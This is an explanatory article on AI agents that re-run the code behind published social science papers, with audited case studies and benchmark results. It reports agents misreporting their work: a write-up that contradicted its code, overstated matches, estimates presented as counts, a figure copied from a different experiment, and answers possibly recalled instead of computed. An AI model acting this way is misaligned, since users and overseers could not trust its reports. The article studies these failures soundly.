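# Using an AI assistant to check a published result by re-running its code: what the check shows and how it goes wrong

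## What it means to check a published result by running its code

To produce most of the numbers in a quantitative research paper, the authors write code to analyse their data and copy the output into their tables. When they also publish the data and code, anyone with the right software can run the analysis again and see whether the same numbers appear. This is called a computational reproduction, and it is one of the more basic tests of a published result. It can also be slow. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which teams of researchers spent an average of 13 active days on each paper, including time for some further tests.

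Language models can now do much of this work. An agent is a language model that can open files, edit code, run commands and read the output. The software that gives the model these tools is its harness; Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. A user gives the agent a paper and its files, asks whether the results reproduce, and receives a written verdict. How far to trust that verdict depends on both the agent and what re-running code can establish, whoever does it.

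### Four checks on one study

In an invented study of free school breakfasts, researchers compare 412 pupils at ten schools, five of which serve breakfast, and conclude that breakfast raises maths scores by 3.2 points.

A checker who downloads the researchers' data, runs their script and looks for 3.2 in the output is testing computational reproducibility, which means whether the same data and code give the published numbers again. The checker can do this without judging the paper's claim about breakfast or its statistical methods.

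In a reanalysis, the checker uses the same data but writes new code from the methods section, without consulting the original script. Suppose the researchers wrote that they adjusted for each pupil's score in the previous year and left out pupils who changed school. The script would show whether they left out a child who moved in the last week of term, but the written description may not, so two careful people could get 3.2 and 2.9. Reanalysis therefore tests the description as much as the number. In *The reliability of replications* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2025), 85 teams tried to reproduce one study of immigration and policy preferences. A result counted as agreeing with the published one if it had the same sign and fell on the same side of the cutoff for statistical significance. Teams with the original code agreed 95.7% of the time, compared with 89.3% for teams that had only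 a description of the methods and results.

A robustness check keeps the data and changes a defensible choice in the analysis. The checker might drop the adjustment for last year's score, or exclude a school whose pupils did unusually well. If the estimate falls from 3.2 to 0.4, the finding depends on a decision that another competent researcher could have made differently. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues collected several thousand such re-estimates. Of the estimates that were originally statistically significant, 72% stayed significant and kept their direction. The share was lowest, at 45%, when the check changed how the outcome was measured.

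Replication means testing the claim on newly collected data, here on other pupils in another year. It is the check that can show that the original 412 was a fluke. About half of social science findings held up in a large project that Dolan covers in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (2026), with similar rates in economics, education, business, sociology and political science.

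In practice, researchers don't use these terms consistently. *A framework for evaluating reproducibility and replicability in economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2025) distinguishes five types of check. Its "recreate reproducibility" is roughly reanalysis, and it splits replication into direct and conceptual kinds. Many researchers use "replication" for all of these checks. The Institute for Replication, which led the economics and political science project, brings teams together to re-run other people's code at one-day events called replication games. A request to "replicate this paper" is therefore ambiguous, and a user who wants an agent to run the authors' code should ask for that explicitly.

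### What a replication package contains

A replication package is the data, code and instructions that authors deposit with a paper. A complete one for the breakfast study would include the raw data (exam results as the schools sent them, and the breakfast registers) and a cleaning script that merges the two and drops the pupils who moved. It would also include the 412-row dataset that the cleaning script produces, and an analysis script that calculates the 3.2 from those rows. A README file would explain what each file is and what order to run the scripts in.

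Reiss, Adler and colleagues, in *Improving computational reproducibility in the social sciences*, recommend several additions:

- one controller script that calls all the others in order
- a record of exact software versions
- a fixed random seed for any step that involves chance
- a data dictionary that explains each variable
- comments that tie blocks of code to tables in the paper

Replication packages often lack a clear README. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) summarises the work of 67 teams on 64 articles from a leading psychology journal. Only 16 teams found the README clear. Fourteen of those 16 packages reproduced fully from the final dataset, compared with about half of the packages with an unclear README or none. The groups are small, and a clear README may simply be the mark of an organised researcher, as Brodeur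 et al. point out.

### How an agent works through a package

The agent starts by listing the files and reading the README, the scripts and the paper. It uses these to work out which programming language and packages the analysis needs, installs them, and runs the code.

The first run may well fail, usually for mundane reasons. Reiss and colleagues attribute many failures to routine omissions: a step that someone did by hand and never recorded, a software package that has since changed, a data file without labels. File paths are another common cause, since a script may look for its data in a folder that exists only on the author's laptop. The harness passes the error message back, the agent edits the path or installs an older version of the package, and the code runs again. This repeats until the script finishes or the agent gives up. If the script finishes, the agent still has to find the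 right number in the output. The breakfast script might print forty coefficients, only one of which corresponds to the 3.2 in the paper. The agent compares the two figures and writes its report.

The report's worth depends partly on how this loop works. At each step the model produces text, some of which is a command. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the model's input, which consists of text, files and images, such as a chart the script has drawn. The model receives nothing else, so it sees only the rows and summaries of the dataset that some program has returned, and only the output of the calculation. If the cleaning script silently discards sixty pupils, the agent has no sign of it unless it runs a command that counts the rows.

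The model writes the final report at the end from the same material, and nothing ensures that the report matches the record of what happened. The model could write "all results in the main table match" after comparing every cell, three cells, or none, and a reader couldn't tell which from the sentence alone. Agents' reports sometimes omit or misdescribe what the agent did. The log of commands and outputs is better evidence than the report, though few users will want to read all of it.

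### What each verdict says about the claim

For a single published number, the check can end in a match, a mismatch, code that would not run, or missing data.

A match shows that the deposited code, applied to the deposited data, yields the published number. This makes it unlikely that the authors mistyped the figure or took it from an earlier version of the analysis. But a match does not show that the code is right. If the breakfast script mislabels a comparison school as a breakfast school, everyone who runs it will get the same 3.2.

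Errors of this kind are not rare. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues found coding errors in 26 of 110 studies, not counting trivial faults such as broken paths. Some were serious, including datasets with very large numbers of duplicated observations and treatment variables with the wrong values for many or all observations. They stress that a paper can reproduce fully even when its code contains errors. They expect the true share of studies with errors to be higher, because many packages lack the raw data and cleaning code needed to find more. Even if the code is correct and 3.2 is an accurate calculation, the claim about breakfast could be false, because the schools that served breakfast might also have had better teachers.

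A mismatch shows that the package and the paper differ somewhere, but not where. The authors may have made a mistake in the paper or deposited the wrong version of a file, or the checker may have made a mistake. The software may also have changed. One team in the economics and political science project used a different version of the authors' own software and found noteworthy differences in the size and significance of the estimates. Some of the psychology packages appeared to have changed after publication, which makes it hard to know whether a discrepancy was there from the start.

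The size of a mismatch also matters. In 13 of the 110 economics and political science studies, the teams found transcription issues, typically rounding errors or small numerical differences that did not change the conclusions. Some procedures give a different answer each time they run, so Reiss and colleagues suggest that authors state in advance what range of results is acceptable. A mismatch is a reason to look further, and a stronger one when the checker is rarely wrong.

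When code won't run, the failure mainly tells the reader about the package. Breakfast could raise scores by exactly 3.2 points and the script could still crash because a file is missing. The claim then lacks the modest support that a match would have given it. The economics and political science teams used a ten-level scale from the Social Science Reproduction Platform, which puts code that fails to run on the same level as code that produces different numbers. That may be convenient for grading packages, but a reader assessing the claim needs to distinguish between the two.

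Missing data is even weaker evidence about whether a claim is true, and a paper may not disclose that data is missing. In *Challenges in the Computational Reproducibility of Linear Regression Analyses*, Jones, Barnett, Hartel and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of 95 health papers from *PLOS ONE*. Of these, 68 reported that data was available, but 25 of the 68 lacked the data needed to reproduce the regressions. Data may be missing for good reasons, such as patients' privacy, but without it there is no new number to compare with the published one, and the checker can accurately report only that the check did not take place.

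### How often people succeed

Any success rate for agents needs a human rate beside it, and two recent ones look very far apart. In the economics and political science project, which covered 110 articles from 12 leading journals, more than 85% of the published claims were computationally reproducible. In the psychology project, 58.2% of articles were fully reproducible when teams started from the authors' final dataset, and 28.4% when they started from the raw data. (The percentages fit the 67 team reports, of which they make up 39 and 19, and not the 64 articles.)

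The higher success rate in economics and political science could reflect journal checks and article selection rather than better code. All 12 economics and political science journals require authors to share data and code, and most check before publication that the code gives roughly the reported output. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues were therefore mostly repeating a test that the papers had already passed. They also included only articles for which at least the final dataset was available. Among the psychology articles, final datasets were fully available for 74.6% and analysis scripts for 70.1%. If every full success came from an article with a complete final dataset, the success rate among those articles was 39 out of 50, or 78%, which closes much of the gap.

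The result also depends on which data the check starts from. The 85% pools papers that reproduced from raw data with papers that reproduced only from the final dataset, because the authors had supplied nothing earlier. A minority of the packages included raw data and cleaning code (the article gives the share as about 30% in one place and about 45% in another), so for many of these papers nobody tested the steps before the final dataset. The psychology project scored those steps separately, and the result was poor largely because files were missing. Raw data were fully available for 46.3% of articles, and cleaning scripts for the same share. The 85% is therefore comparable to the 58.2%, while the 28.4% reflects a harder test.

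Different scoring rules explain part of the remaining difference. The economics and political science teams fixed paths and added missing packages without counting either as a failure, and they graded only the claims they had chosen to investigate. The psychology project had a middle grade, "partially reproducible", which covered another 32.8% of articles from the final dataset and would bring psychology's rate to 91% if counted as success.

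According to Reiss and colleagues, published reproducibility rates in the social sciences range from below 20% of papers, when missing code and data count as failure, to over 85% of claims at journals that require sharing. Missing data alone can lower the rate. According to the University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility*, only 24% of 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 had available data.

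An agent's success rate therefore means little unless we know which packages it worked on and what data it started from. An agent that reproduces 85% of claims from economics packages that a journal has already tested is doing about as well as people do. If it reported fully reproducing 85% of the psychology articles from raw data, that would be suspicious, because fewer than half of them came with complete raw data.

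## Documented checks, and what people found when they audited them

A success rate doesn't show what an agent did on any one paper. Three checks from the first four months of 2026 left enough of a record to follow in detail. The first checked a study of voting by mail, and a researcher repeated the agent's work by hand. The other two checked a study of voting from jail and a study of musical dislikes. No outside researcher appears to have confirmed either of these, but anyone can compare the agent's numbers with those in the original paper, and the comparison reveals mistakes that neither write-up mentions.

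### Voting by mail

In 2020 Daniel Thompson, Jennifer Wu, Jesse Yoder and Andrew Hall published a study of universal voting by mail, in which officials post a ballot to every registered voter. Counties in California, Utah and Washington adopted the policy at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in counties that had switched with changes over the same years in those that hadn't. Turnout rose by about two percentage points, and the Democratic share of the vote moved very little.

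Hall, a political economist at Stanford, gave this paper to Claude Code at the start of January 2026. He told Grossmann (2026), in *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*, that he first gave the PDF and the replication package to the ordinary chat version of Claude and asked for a plan. The plan became a long instruction file that listed the analyses to run, the Python packages to use and web addresses for new data. Claude Code worked through the file one module at a time, starting with the published tables. After each module it tested its code, reported back and asked whether to continue, and Hall says that answering yes was almost all he did. The whole job, which included adding three later election years and writing a new paper, took less than an hour.

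Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA, then did the same work by hand. *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* (Straus and Hall, 2026) reports the results. Hall was not neutral, since he had co-written the original study and run the agent, but Straus did the audit independently of him.

Claude started from the authors' final dataset and did not rebuild it from raw data. It also translated their Stata code into Python, so this was not quite a computational reproduction in the strict sense. Straus wrote his own version in R, and both versions produced coefficients that matched the two published tables exactly.

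The only number that did not match was the sample size for the regressions that pool races for president, governor and senator. Claude and Straus each had 1,998 observations, but the published table lists 1,881. Straus thinks the likely cause is that two regression packages differ in how they treat singletons, which are groups with only one observation. These regressions give every county its own baseline, so if a county had only one row of data, its baseline would fit that row perfectly and the row would add nothing to the estimate. Some packages drop such rows and report a smaller sample, while others keep them. The coefficient is the same either way, which would explain why the other numbers matched.

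Straus's explanation doesn't seem to fit these numbers, although what it describes can happen. The three states have 126 counties, and his code groups the rows only by county and by state and year. For 117 rows to be singletons, most counties would need to have only one row each. The rest would then need to hold the other 1,881 rows, more than the elections of that period could produce. The gap is also exactly three rows for each of Washington's 39 counties, so perhaps one count includes three statewide races that the other leaves out. Straus did not test his explanation, and running the paper's own Stata script would probably show whether it is right. His summary table lists 1,998 as the original sample size, so a reader who looks only at the table will not see the discrepancy.

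Claude probably didn't miscount, because Straus got the same 1,998 in a different language. The published 1,881 is still unexplained. Hall recalls that Claude reported an exact match at this stage, but only the coefficients matched exactly.

Extending the study to the 2020, 2022 and 2024 elections was harder, because Claude had to find the data. Where Claude and Straus had both collected data on the same election, their figures were almost identical. Claude also dated the policy correctly for 29 of the 30 California counties that had adopted it. It gave 2024 instead of 2025 for Imperial County, a mistake Straus had also made at first because the official website was unclear.

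Claude's main error was leaving out six races: governor in Utah and Washington in 2020 and 2024, and Senate in both states in 2024. Hall says the instructions clearly covered them. Claude also calculated turnout from votes for president, which was not the original paper's definition and meant losing some observations. The table compares the results. The vote-share estimates allow each county its own curved trend over time, so that counties already becoming more Democratic do not distort them.

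| | Original (to 2018) | Claude (to 2024) | Audit, original rule for who has the policy | Audit, all of California counted from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on Democratic vote share | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Observations | 1,998 | 2,376 | 2,609 | 2,609 |
| Effect on turnout, without trends | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| Observations | 1,240 | 1,492 | 1,647 | 1,647 |

Claude's 0.003 and the audit's 0.004 are effects of 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points. Each has a standard error of 0.003, so the gap between them doesn't matter. The last column matters more. The original study counted a California county as having the policy once it adopted a state programme called the Voter's Choice Act. But in 2020 California began sending every voter a ballot, and it later made this permanent. Claude applied the old rule, as instructed, and did not mention the new law. When Straus counted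 every California county as having the policy from 2020, the estimate more than doubled. His alternative also has a serious problem, because it leaves no county without the policy to compare with after that date. Hall thinks most research assistants would have done what Claude did, and that only an exceptional one would have raised the issue.

Claude did worst on the analyses that went beyond the original paper. It skipped the first one the instructions asked for, a comparison of the policy's effect before and after 2018. Straus ran that comparison with county trends included and found a noticeably smaller effect on Democratic vote share in the later period. Claude also dropped the county trends from its later analyses, although the original conclusions depended on them. One of its robustness checks left out 2024, although the instructions had suggested leaving out 2020.

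Claude's description of one analysis was also wrong, or at least didn't match its code. Claude wrote in the paper that it had included only California counties that eventually adopted the programme, but the code had specific steps to include counties that never did. Straus could not work out exactly what had happened. Someone reading only the finished paper would have had no reason to doubt the description. Claude also kept sparse records of how it had collected the data, which Straus and Hall attributed partly to their own prompt.

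### Voting from jail

Most people in American county jails are awaiting trial or serving short sentences for minor offences. Those who are otherwise eligible keep the right to vote, but they depend on jail staff to get a ballot. To measure how much this reduces turnout, Anna Harvey and Orion Taylor matched the rosters of 936 jails to voter files. They compared registered voters who entered a jail during the 2020 voting period with those who entered the same jail shortly after the election. They found that people held for the whole voting period were 41% less likely to vote, and that Black voters held that long were 68% less likely.

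In April 2026 an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 checked the study's replication package. Its write-up, *Voting from jail, reproduced* (2026), appeared in the *Agentic Journal of Political Science* under the name comradeS. The agent added a missing software package, installed an older version of another and ran the authors' code in about twenty minutes. It compared around fifty numbers with the published ones and reported that 47 matched to four decimal places. It also listed two figures that did not match, three choices that it said the authors had not documented, and a "new finding".

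The reproduction looks sound. The main coefficients and sample sizes agree with those in Harvey and Taylor's March 2024 manuscript, *Voting From Jail*. But the claim about four decimal places is too strong. The agent's own table gives the published values to three places at most, and it marks several as "exact" where the published value has an approximation sign.

The two mismatches are false alarms, at least when judged against the manuscript. Harvey and Taylor used three comparison groups, people who entered jail within 7, 21 or 42 days after the election, and their 41% is the average of the three results. The agent averaged 43.4%, 40.4% and 38.5% and got 40.1%, but the correct average is 40.8%, which rounds to 41%.

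The agent obtained 60% for Black voters instead of the published 68%, apparently because it used the wrong table. It took its figures from an appendix table, and the turnout rates it quotes match a table in the manuscript that includes states where a data company had predicted voters' race. The 68% comes from the main analysis, which covers only states that record race. The three results in that analysis range from 62.7% to 73.4% and average 67.6%.

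The agent also tried to explain why the percentages had fallen since an earlier version of the study. Harvey and Taylor's 2022 working paper, *Voting From Jail*, had reported 46% overall and 78% for Black voters. The agent decided that the estimates were unchanged and that the authors had only averaged them differently. But the largest results for any comparison group in the 2024 main analysis are 43.3% and 73.4%, so no average of them could be 46% or 78%, and something in the data or the analysis must have changed.

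The agent also presented the choice of statistical model as a discovery, although the manuscript already reported it. The agent correctly pointed out that the code fits a linear probability model, which is an ordinary regression on a yes-or-no outcome, and not a logistic regression. The difference matters because a coefficient of −0.137 in a linear probability model means that the probability of voting falls by 13.7 percentage points, while in a logistic regression it would refer to the logarithm of the odds and the fall would be about three points. Harvey and Taylor label the results in their main tables "OLS estimates" of the effect on the probability of voting, and using OLS (ordinary least squares) on a yes-or-no outcome gives a linear probability model.

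Other items on the agent's list are similar. The agent wrote that Harvey and Taylor did not report which baselines they used when testing whether the groups were comparable, but a note under the relevant table gives them. It also objected that the code searches many possible voting periods for one that passes this test. Harvey and Taylor report that the full voting period passes, as does every shorter one they tried, so there was little to gain from searching. The "new finding" was that the effect rises from 38.5% to 64.1% when the analysis keeps only the most certain matches between jail and voter records. Harvey and Taylor discuss that result in their introduction, and the agent's own table lists roughly 64% among the published values.

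The manuscript is two years older than the journal article that the agent was checking, and the authors may have cut or reworded some of these passages. If they did, one or two of the complaints about documentation could be valid. The average would still be wrong, and the finding presented as new would still be one that the agent had already listed as published.

Nobody independent confirmed the report. The journal had no outside reviewer available, so its editor, which is also an AI agent, reviewed the submission itself and accepted it the same day. It disclosed this and told readers to weigh the review accordingly. The editor praised the explanation of the averages as "arithmetic the reader can follow". It noticed that the report lacked the equivalent calculation for Black voters, which might have exposed the wrong table, but treated adding it as an optional improvement.

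The agent did well at the checks that only required running code, but poorly at those that required reading the paper closely. Someone who read only its summary would think Harvey and Taylor had been less open than they were.

### Musical dislikes, without the original code

In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026) had their system work from Bethany Bryson's 1996 paper, which uses a public survey to study the kinds of music Americans dislike. They gave the system none of the original code, so the task was a reanalysis.

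The system receives the paper, the codebook explaining the survey's variables, and the survey data, which the researchers had already cut down to variables that might be relevant. The model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, writes a specification of the table it has to produce, then writes Python code and runs it. It compares the output with the published table and gives itself a score out of 100. If the score is below 95, it lists the differences and tries again to match the published numbers, up to 100 times.

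The best scores for the three tables in Bryson's paper were 74, 63 and 85, and the best score for its one figure was 95. Neither regression table matched the original exactly. In the first, the effect of education was −0.332 where Bryson had −0.322, and one of the samples had 758 people instead of 787. The effect of being Hispanic had the wrong sign, although it was small and not statistically significant in either version. Bryson had not explained how she identified Hispanic respondents, which caused problems from the start. One early attempt treated the answer as missing for 93% of people and ran a regression on the 37 who remained.

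The second table contains the paper's main theoretical result, that people with more racist attitudes are more likely to dislike music associated with minority groups. The system got a coefficient of 0.132, against the original 0.130, even though its analysis used 549 people instead of Bryson's 644 and lacked the Hispanic variable. Two analyses that differ this much would not normally agree so closely, so the match is partly due to luck or to aiming for the published number.

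The third table should have been the easiest, because it only counts how many people gave each answer about 18 kinds of music. The system got the counts for every rating right, from "like very much" to "dislike very much", but its counts for people who gave no rating were wrong. Bryson divides these into people who said they didn't know much about the music and people who did not answer. For Latin music she has 221 and 12, and the system has 210 and 23, though both pairs add up to 233.

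The totals agree for all 18 kinds of music, and the system's "don't know" count is always 90% of the total, rounded to a whole number. Survey answers don't split that regularly. The code almost certainly applied a fixed 90:10 split, perhaps because the data file did not separate the two groups, so these 36 numbers look like estimates that the system presented as counts. Kubota and colleagues attribute the differences to ambiguity in how the survey codes missing answers, and do not mention the pattern. The numbers don't affect Bryson's argument, but a checker that fills gaps this way could do the same with numbers an argument depends on.

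No outside team has reported repeating the exercise, although the researchers have published the code and output. Two co-authors, a graduate student and an undergraduate, spent about 45 hours attempting the same tables and figure by hand. The system's four runs cost about $55 in total.

The students were slightly closer on some results in the first table. They did worse on the rest and failed to find the link between racism and musical dislikes, with a coefficient of only 0.021. In the third table they counted 449 people for every kind of music, although the survey had about 1,600, probably because they excluded anyone with a missing answer to any of the questions. Kubota and colleagues conclude that their system performed about as well as the humans, and sometimes better. On this paper that seems fair, but matching the students is a weak test because they did poorly, and they were also part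 of the project.

### How far a single case goes

Claude Code recovered the coefficients in two published tables exactly, with almost no help, and an agent that reproduced a study's main coefficients went on to raise false alarms about it. These cases show that both outcomes are possible, but not how often they happen. Hall told Grossmann that his own project was close to a best case because it extended an existing design with well-organised public data. People also choose which checks to write up, and they are less likely to report dull or failed ones.

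Each case is also a single run, or the best of many. In the music project, the system's average score on the first regression table was 39.6 and its best was 74, so a user who stopped after one attempt would probably have received a much worse answer. Nobody ran Claude Code on the voting study a second time to see whether it would leave out the same races. The models also change quickly. Hall, who had been testing them for years, said that Claude Opus 4.5, released only weeks earlier, was the first that really worked for this.

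These cases can't show how often an agent misses an error in the original, because no errors were known beforehand. Measuring that requires papers with known mistakes, as in Wiebe's test, *Can AI do replications?* Many papers would also have to be audited to estimate how often a reported discrepancy is real.

The human checks also had faults. Straus misdated a county before correcting himself, and his explanation for the 117 missing observations doesn't fit the numbers. The students lost most of their sample. When an agent and a person disagree, the person may be wrong, and the only way to find out who is right is to check the data and the code.

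## Getting the code to run and recovering the published number

The agent that checked the voting-from-jail study had an easy case, because it had to add only one software package and install an older version of another before the code would run. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a study of R files in Harvard Dataverse, a public research archive, in which only 25% ran on the first attempt. In another study it cites, over 90% of published Jupyter notebooks (documents that combine code with its output) did not record which outside packages they needed. An agent will therefore often have to repair the code before it can check the result.

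### Why code fails on another machine

A script depends on software and files that its author's computer already has, so the author may never notice that the script needs them. *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, lists what stopped Codex when it worked through 54 social science replication packages. One R script used functions from an R package that it never loaded, presumably because the author had already loaded it by hand. Other scripts were written to read data from folders on the author's own C: drive or in the author's Dropbox. Two needed to get the name of the open file from RStudio, the program in which many people write R, and failed because RStudio wasn't running. Three replication packages needed Stata, a commercial program that wasn't on the test machine.

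Software also changes after a paper comes out. One Python script used the "append" function from pandas, a popular library for tables of data, but version 2 of pandas no longer has that function. A missing function produces an error message, but if an update changes a default setting, the script may finish normally and give a different number.

Some failures can't be fixed by changing the code. One paper's code downloads its dataset from a web address that no longer works. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) revisited 67 political science studies whose main estimates people had already reproduced by hand for an earlier project, and the replication packages for 12 of them were no longer publicly available.

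Methods that draw random samples can give a slightly different result on each run. Alizadeh and colleagues ran one package three times and got 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38 for the same figure. Setting a seed makes the computer draw the same samples each time, but this doesn't always work. Xu and Yang point out that the same seed can behave differently on different platforms, and that splitting a calculation across several processors makes the results harder to reproduce. None of this produces an error message, so the agent has to decide whether a small difference is noise or a real discrepancy.

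### How agents repair the code

When there is an error message, it often contains most of the information needed to fix the problem. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) prints a record of a repair by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model was building a self-contained software environment from a list of packages, and the build stopped because the installer couldn't find version 1.7.1 of SciPy, a scientific computing library. The model worked out that this version was incompatible with the installed version of Python, changed the list to specify 1.7.3, and rebuilt the environment successfully.

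Other errors are harder to diagnose. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a script that trains a classifier and uses 16 helper processes to load the data. The helpers communicate through temporary files, and the operating system limits those files' addresses to 108 bytes. The test folder's address was too long, so the script crashed. GPT-5.4, running in Codex, identified the cause and set the number of helpers to zero. The main program then loaded the data itself, which should be slower but doesn't change the analysis.

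The same model did much worse on this paper in another harness, where the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. The agent searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a figure from a different experiment.

Across many runs, Nadgir and colleagues found that agents got the right answer 95.2% of the time when they found the cause of a failure and fixed it directly, but 67.8% of the time when they abandoned the original code and wrote their own. The gap was almost the same (96% against 68%) on the 26 papers where both approaches occurred, so it probably isn't just because agents rewrite code when a package is difficult. Rewriting the code also turns the check from a computational reproduction into a reanalysis.

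Agents can also get stuck. *AutoSOTA* (2026), which describes a system for running and improving AI research code, reports that they commonly switch between equivalent fixes, such as reinstalling an incompatible package or alternating between two wrong file paths. Of the 56 failures that Nadgir and colleagues classified in 390 runs, 14 were timeouts of this kind. In the largest group, with 18 failures, the agent calculated or reported the wrong quantity. In one of these, it calculated four versions of a performance score, including the right one, but reported a different one.

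An agent may also give up too early and blame the authors. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) examined cases where earlier agents had given the lowest of four reproducibility grades to papers that deserved the highest. The most common cause was a file in a different folder from the one where the code was running. In one case, two agents concluded that data was missing without searching the package, which contained all of it.

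Despite these problems, agents save people time. In a small randomised study by Nadgir and colleagues, five members of the research team tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, sometimes by hand and sometimes with Codex running GPT-5.4. Working by hand took about 2.1 times as long. Five of the 25 manual attempts reached the three-hour limit, but none of the 25 agent attempts did, and the agent needed no help in 19 of them. The participants were testing their own hypothesis and knew when they had an agent. They also had no verified answers to compare with, so the study measures speed and not accuracy.

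A user can't rely on an agent's stated confidence to tell when it has gone wrong. After each task, Nadgir and colleagues asked five models running in Codex how confident they were. The models were right 93% of the time, but their average confidence was 32%. Their confidence fell as more commands failed, although the number of failed commands was unrelated to whether the final answer was correct.

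### CORE-Bench

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first tests of whether agents can get a paper's code to run and recover its results from start to finish. It covers 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science, with questions about the output of each paper's code, such as the accuracy of a model or a value shown in a chart. At the easiest level, the agent receives the output and only has to find the answers. At the middle level, it must run the code itself to get the output, using a supplied file that sets up the software. At the hardest level, it gets only the README, code and data, and must install everything itself. The agent passes a paper only if it answers every question correctly, within a tolerance for results that vary between runs.

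The best agent in 2024 used GPT-4o and passed 21% of papers at the hardest level. In December 2025 the team that maintains the test published a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% in the team's own harness, CORE-Agent, and 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code.

Carlini also found that the grading had rejected valid answers in eight tasks, for instance because of tiny rounding differences or because a question had more than one reasonable interpretation. The team removed a ninth task, the one with the dead download link. These corrections raised the score to 95% and left two failures. The mistakes had gone unnoticed while agents were failing most tasks. According to the team's leaderboard page for *Claude Code*, the whole run cost about $87, or roughly $2 per paper.

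Nadgir and colleagues, who include several of the test's creators, later found another 15 errors in the hardest level and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts. In these 20, an agent could find the answer in a file saved from an earlier run without running the code. The team corrected or removed the faulty tasks, added ten new ones and tested a range of models on the resulting 39.

| Model | Harness | Original test | Corrected test |
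|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 42% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 78% (95% after regrading) | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CORE-Agent | not reported | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | not reported | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | CORE-Agent | not reported | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | Codex | not reported | 94.9% |

Scores stayed high after the corrections, so shortcuts don't explain them. The harness can matter as much as the model, but no harness was best for every model. GPT-5.4 scored 44 points lower in CORE-Agent than in Codex, while Opus 4.6 did slightly better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, a difference of only three papers out of 39. It is therefore hard to interpret a GPT-5.4 score without knowing which harness was used.

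These seem to be the newest scores available. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey from September, found no CORE-Bench result later than the 78%, and noted that almost all the results it collected came from models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Newer models could score only a little higher on the corrected test anyway.

The test is easier than much real work, partly by design. Siegel and colleagues took their papers from CodeOcean, a site where researchers deposit code together with a working software environment, and selected 90 of 5,090 entries. Each had to have a README, clearly labelled output and a fairly simple command that ran everything in under 45 minutes. The questions cover a few chosen results from each paper. Most importantly, the researchers had already run the code and excluded anything that didn't work.

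### From single numbers to whole papers

Packages in ordinary archives tend to be messier. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the study of 54 social science packages, presents a test called SocSci-Repro-Bench, which covers political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The test leaves broken paths and missing packages unfixed. The researchers removed saved results and anything that identified the original paper. They wrote 221 tasks, each with an answer such as a coefficient or the largest value in a chart, and gave the agents the data and code but not the paper.

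Claude Code with Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% of tasks correctly, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex answered 62.1%. They answered every task correctly for 78.0% and 35.8% of papers, respectively. All four figures are averages over three runs.

Scores are lower by paper than by task mostly because a paper counts only if all its answers are right, and the test has about four tasks per paper. If each answer has a 93.4% chance of being right, independently of the others, all four will be right 0.934⁴ of the time, or about 76%. That is close to Claude Code's 78.0%. The same calculation for Codex gives 15%, well below its actual 35.8%, because its errors were clustered. When a package wouldn't run, Codex lost every answer for that paper, so its errors were concentrated in fewer papers.

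A real paper may report far more than four numbers. With 40 coefficients, the same error rate and independent errors, Claude Code would get all of them right only about 7% of the time. Real errors probably cluster, so the true figure should be higher, but a full check could still easily contain a mistake even when the accuracy per number is high.

The two agents also failed in different ways. Claude Code got every package to run, so all of its errors were wrong answers. Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of tasks, and about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. A wrong answer is harder to notice than a crash because it can look like a correct one.

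The gap between the two agents may not carry over to other settings. On the corrected CORE-Bench, Codex with the same GPT-5.3-Codex model scored 97.4%, higher than Claude Code with Opus 4.6. The agents also had different instructions in the social science test. Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to run the existing code, but told Codex to write a new script and translate any Stata code into R, because Codex had scored only 47.2% with Claude Code's instructions. The new instructions helped, but they also pushed Codex towards rewriting, which did worse in the tests by Nadgir and colleagues.

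Alizadeh and colleagues also ran Claude Code and Codex on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench, and both agents got every task right. When the researchers removed titles, authors' names and other identifying details, Claude Code got 88.9% of tasks right and Codex 76.5%. The researchers suspect that the agents had retrieved or inferred some of the earlier answers instead of calculating them. That seems plausible, but Codex's rate of failed runs also rose from zero to 16.7%. Editing the packages to hide their origin could have broken some of them.

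### What a test of reproducible papers can't measure

A checker can raise a false alarm, by reporting a discrepancy when the paper is correct, or make a false acceptance, by reporting a match when the code doesn't give the published number. Both tests provide some evidence about false alarms. Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that matched the paper in three manual runs, so a wrong number from an agent would look to a user like a discrepancy. Claude Code made at least one mistake on 22% of the papers, or about 12 of the 54, so anyone who compared its answers with the published tables would have had reason to doubt those papers even though they were fine.

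The tests provide almost no evidence about false acceptance, because measuring it requires papers whose code gives a different number from the published one. If every paper reproduces, a program that ignores the code and repeats the published figures will get a perfect score. Alizadeh and colleagues prevented this copying by withholding the paper, but a real user will normally provide it.

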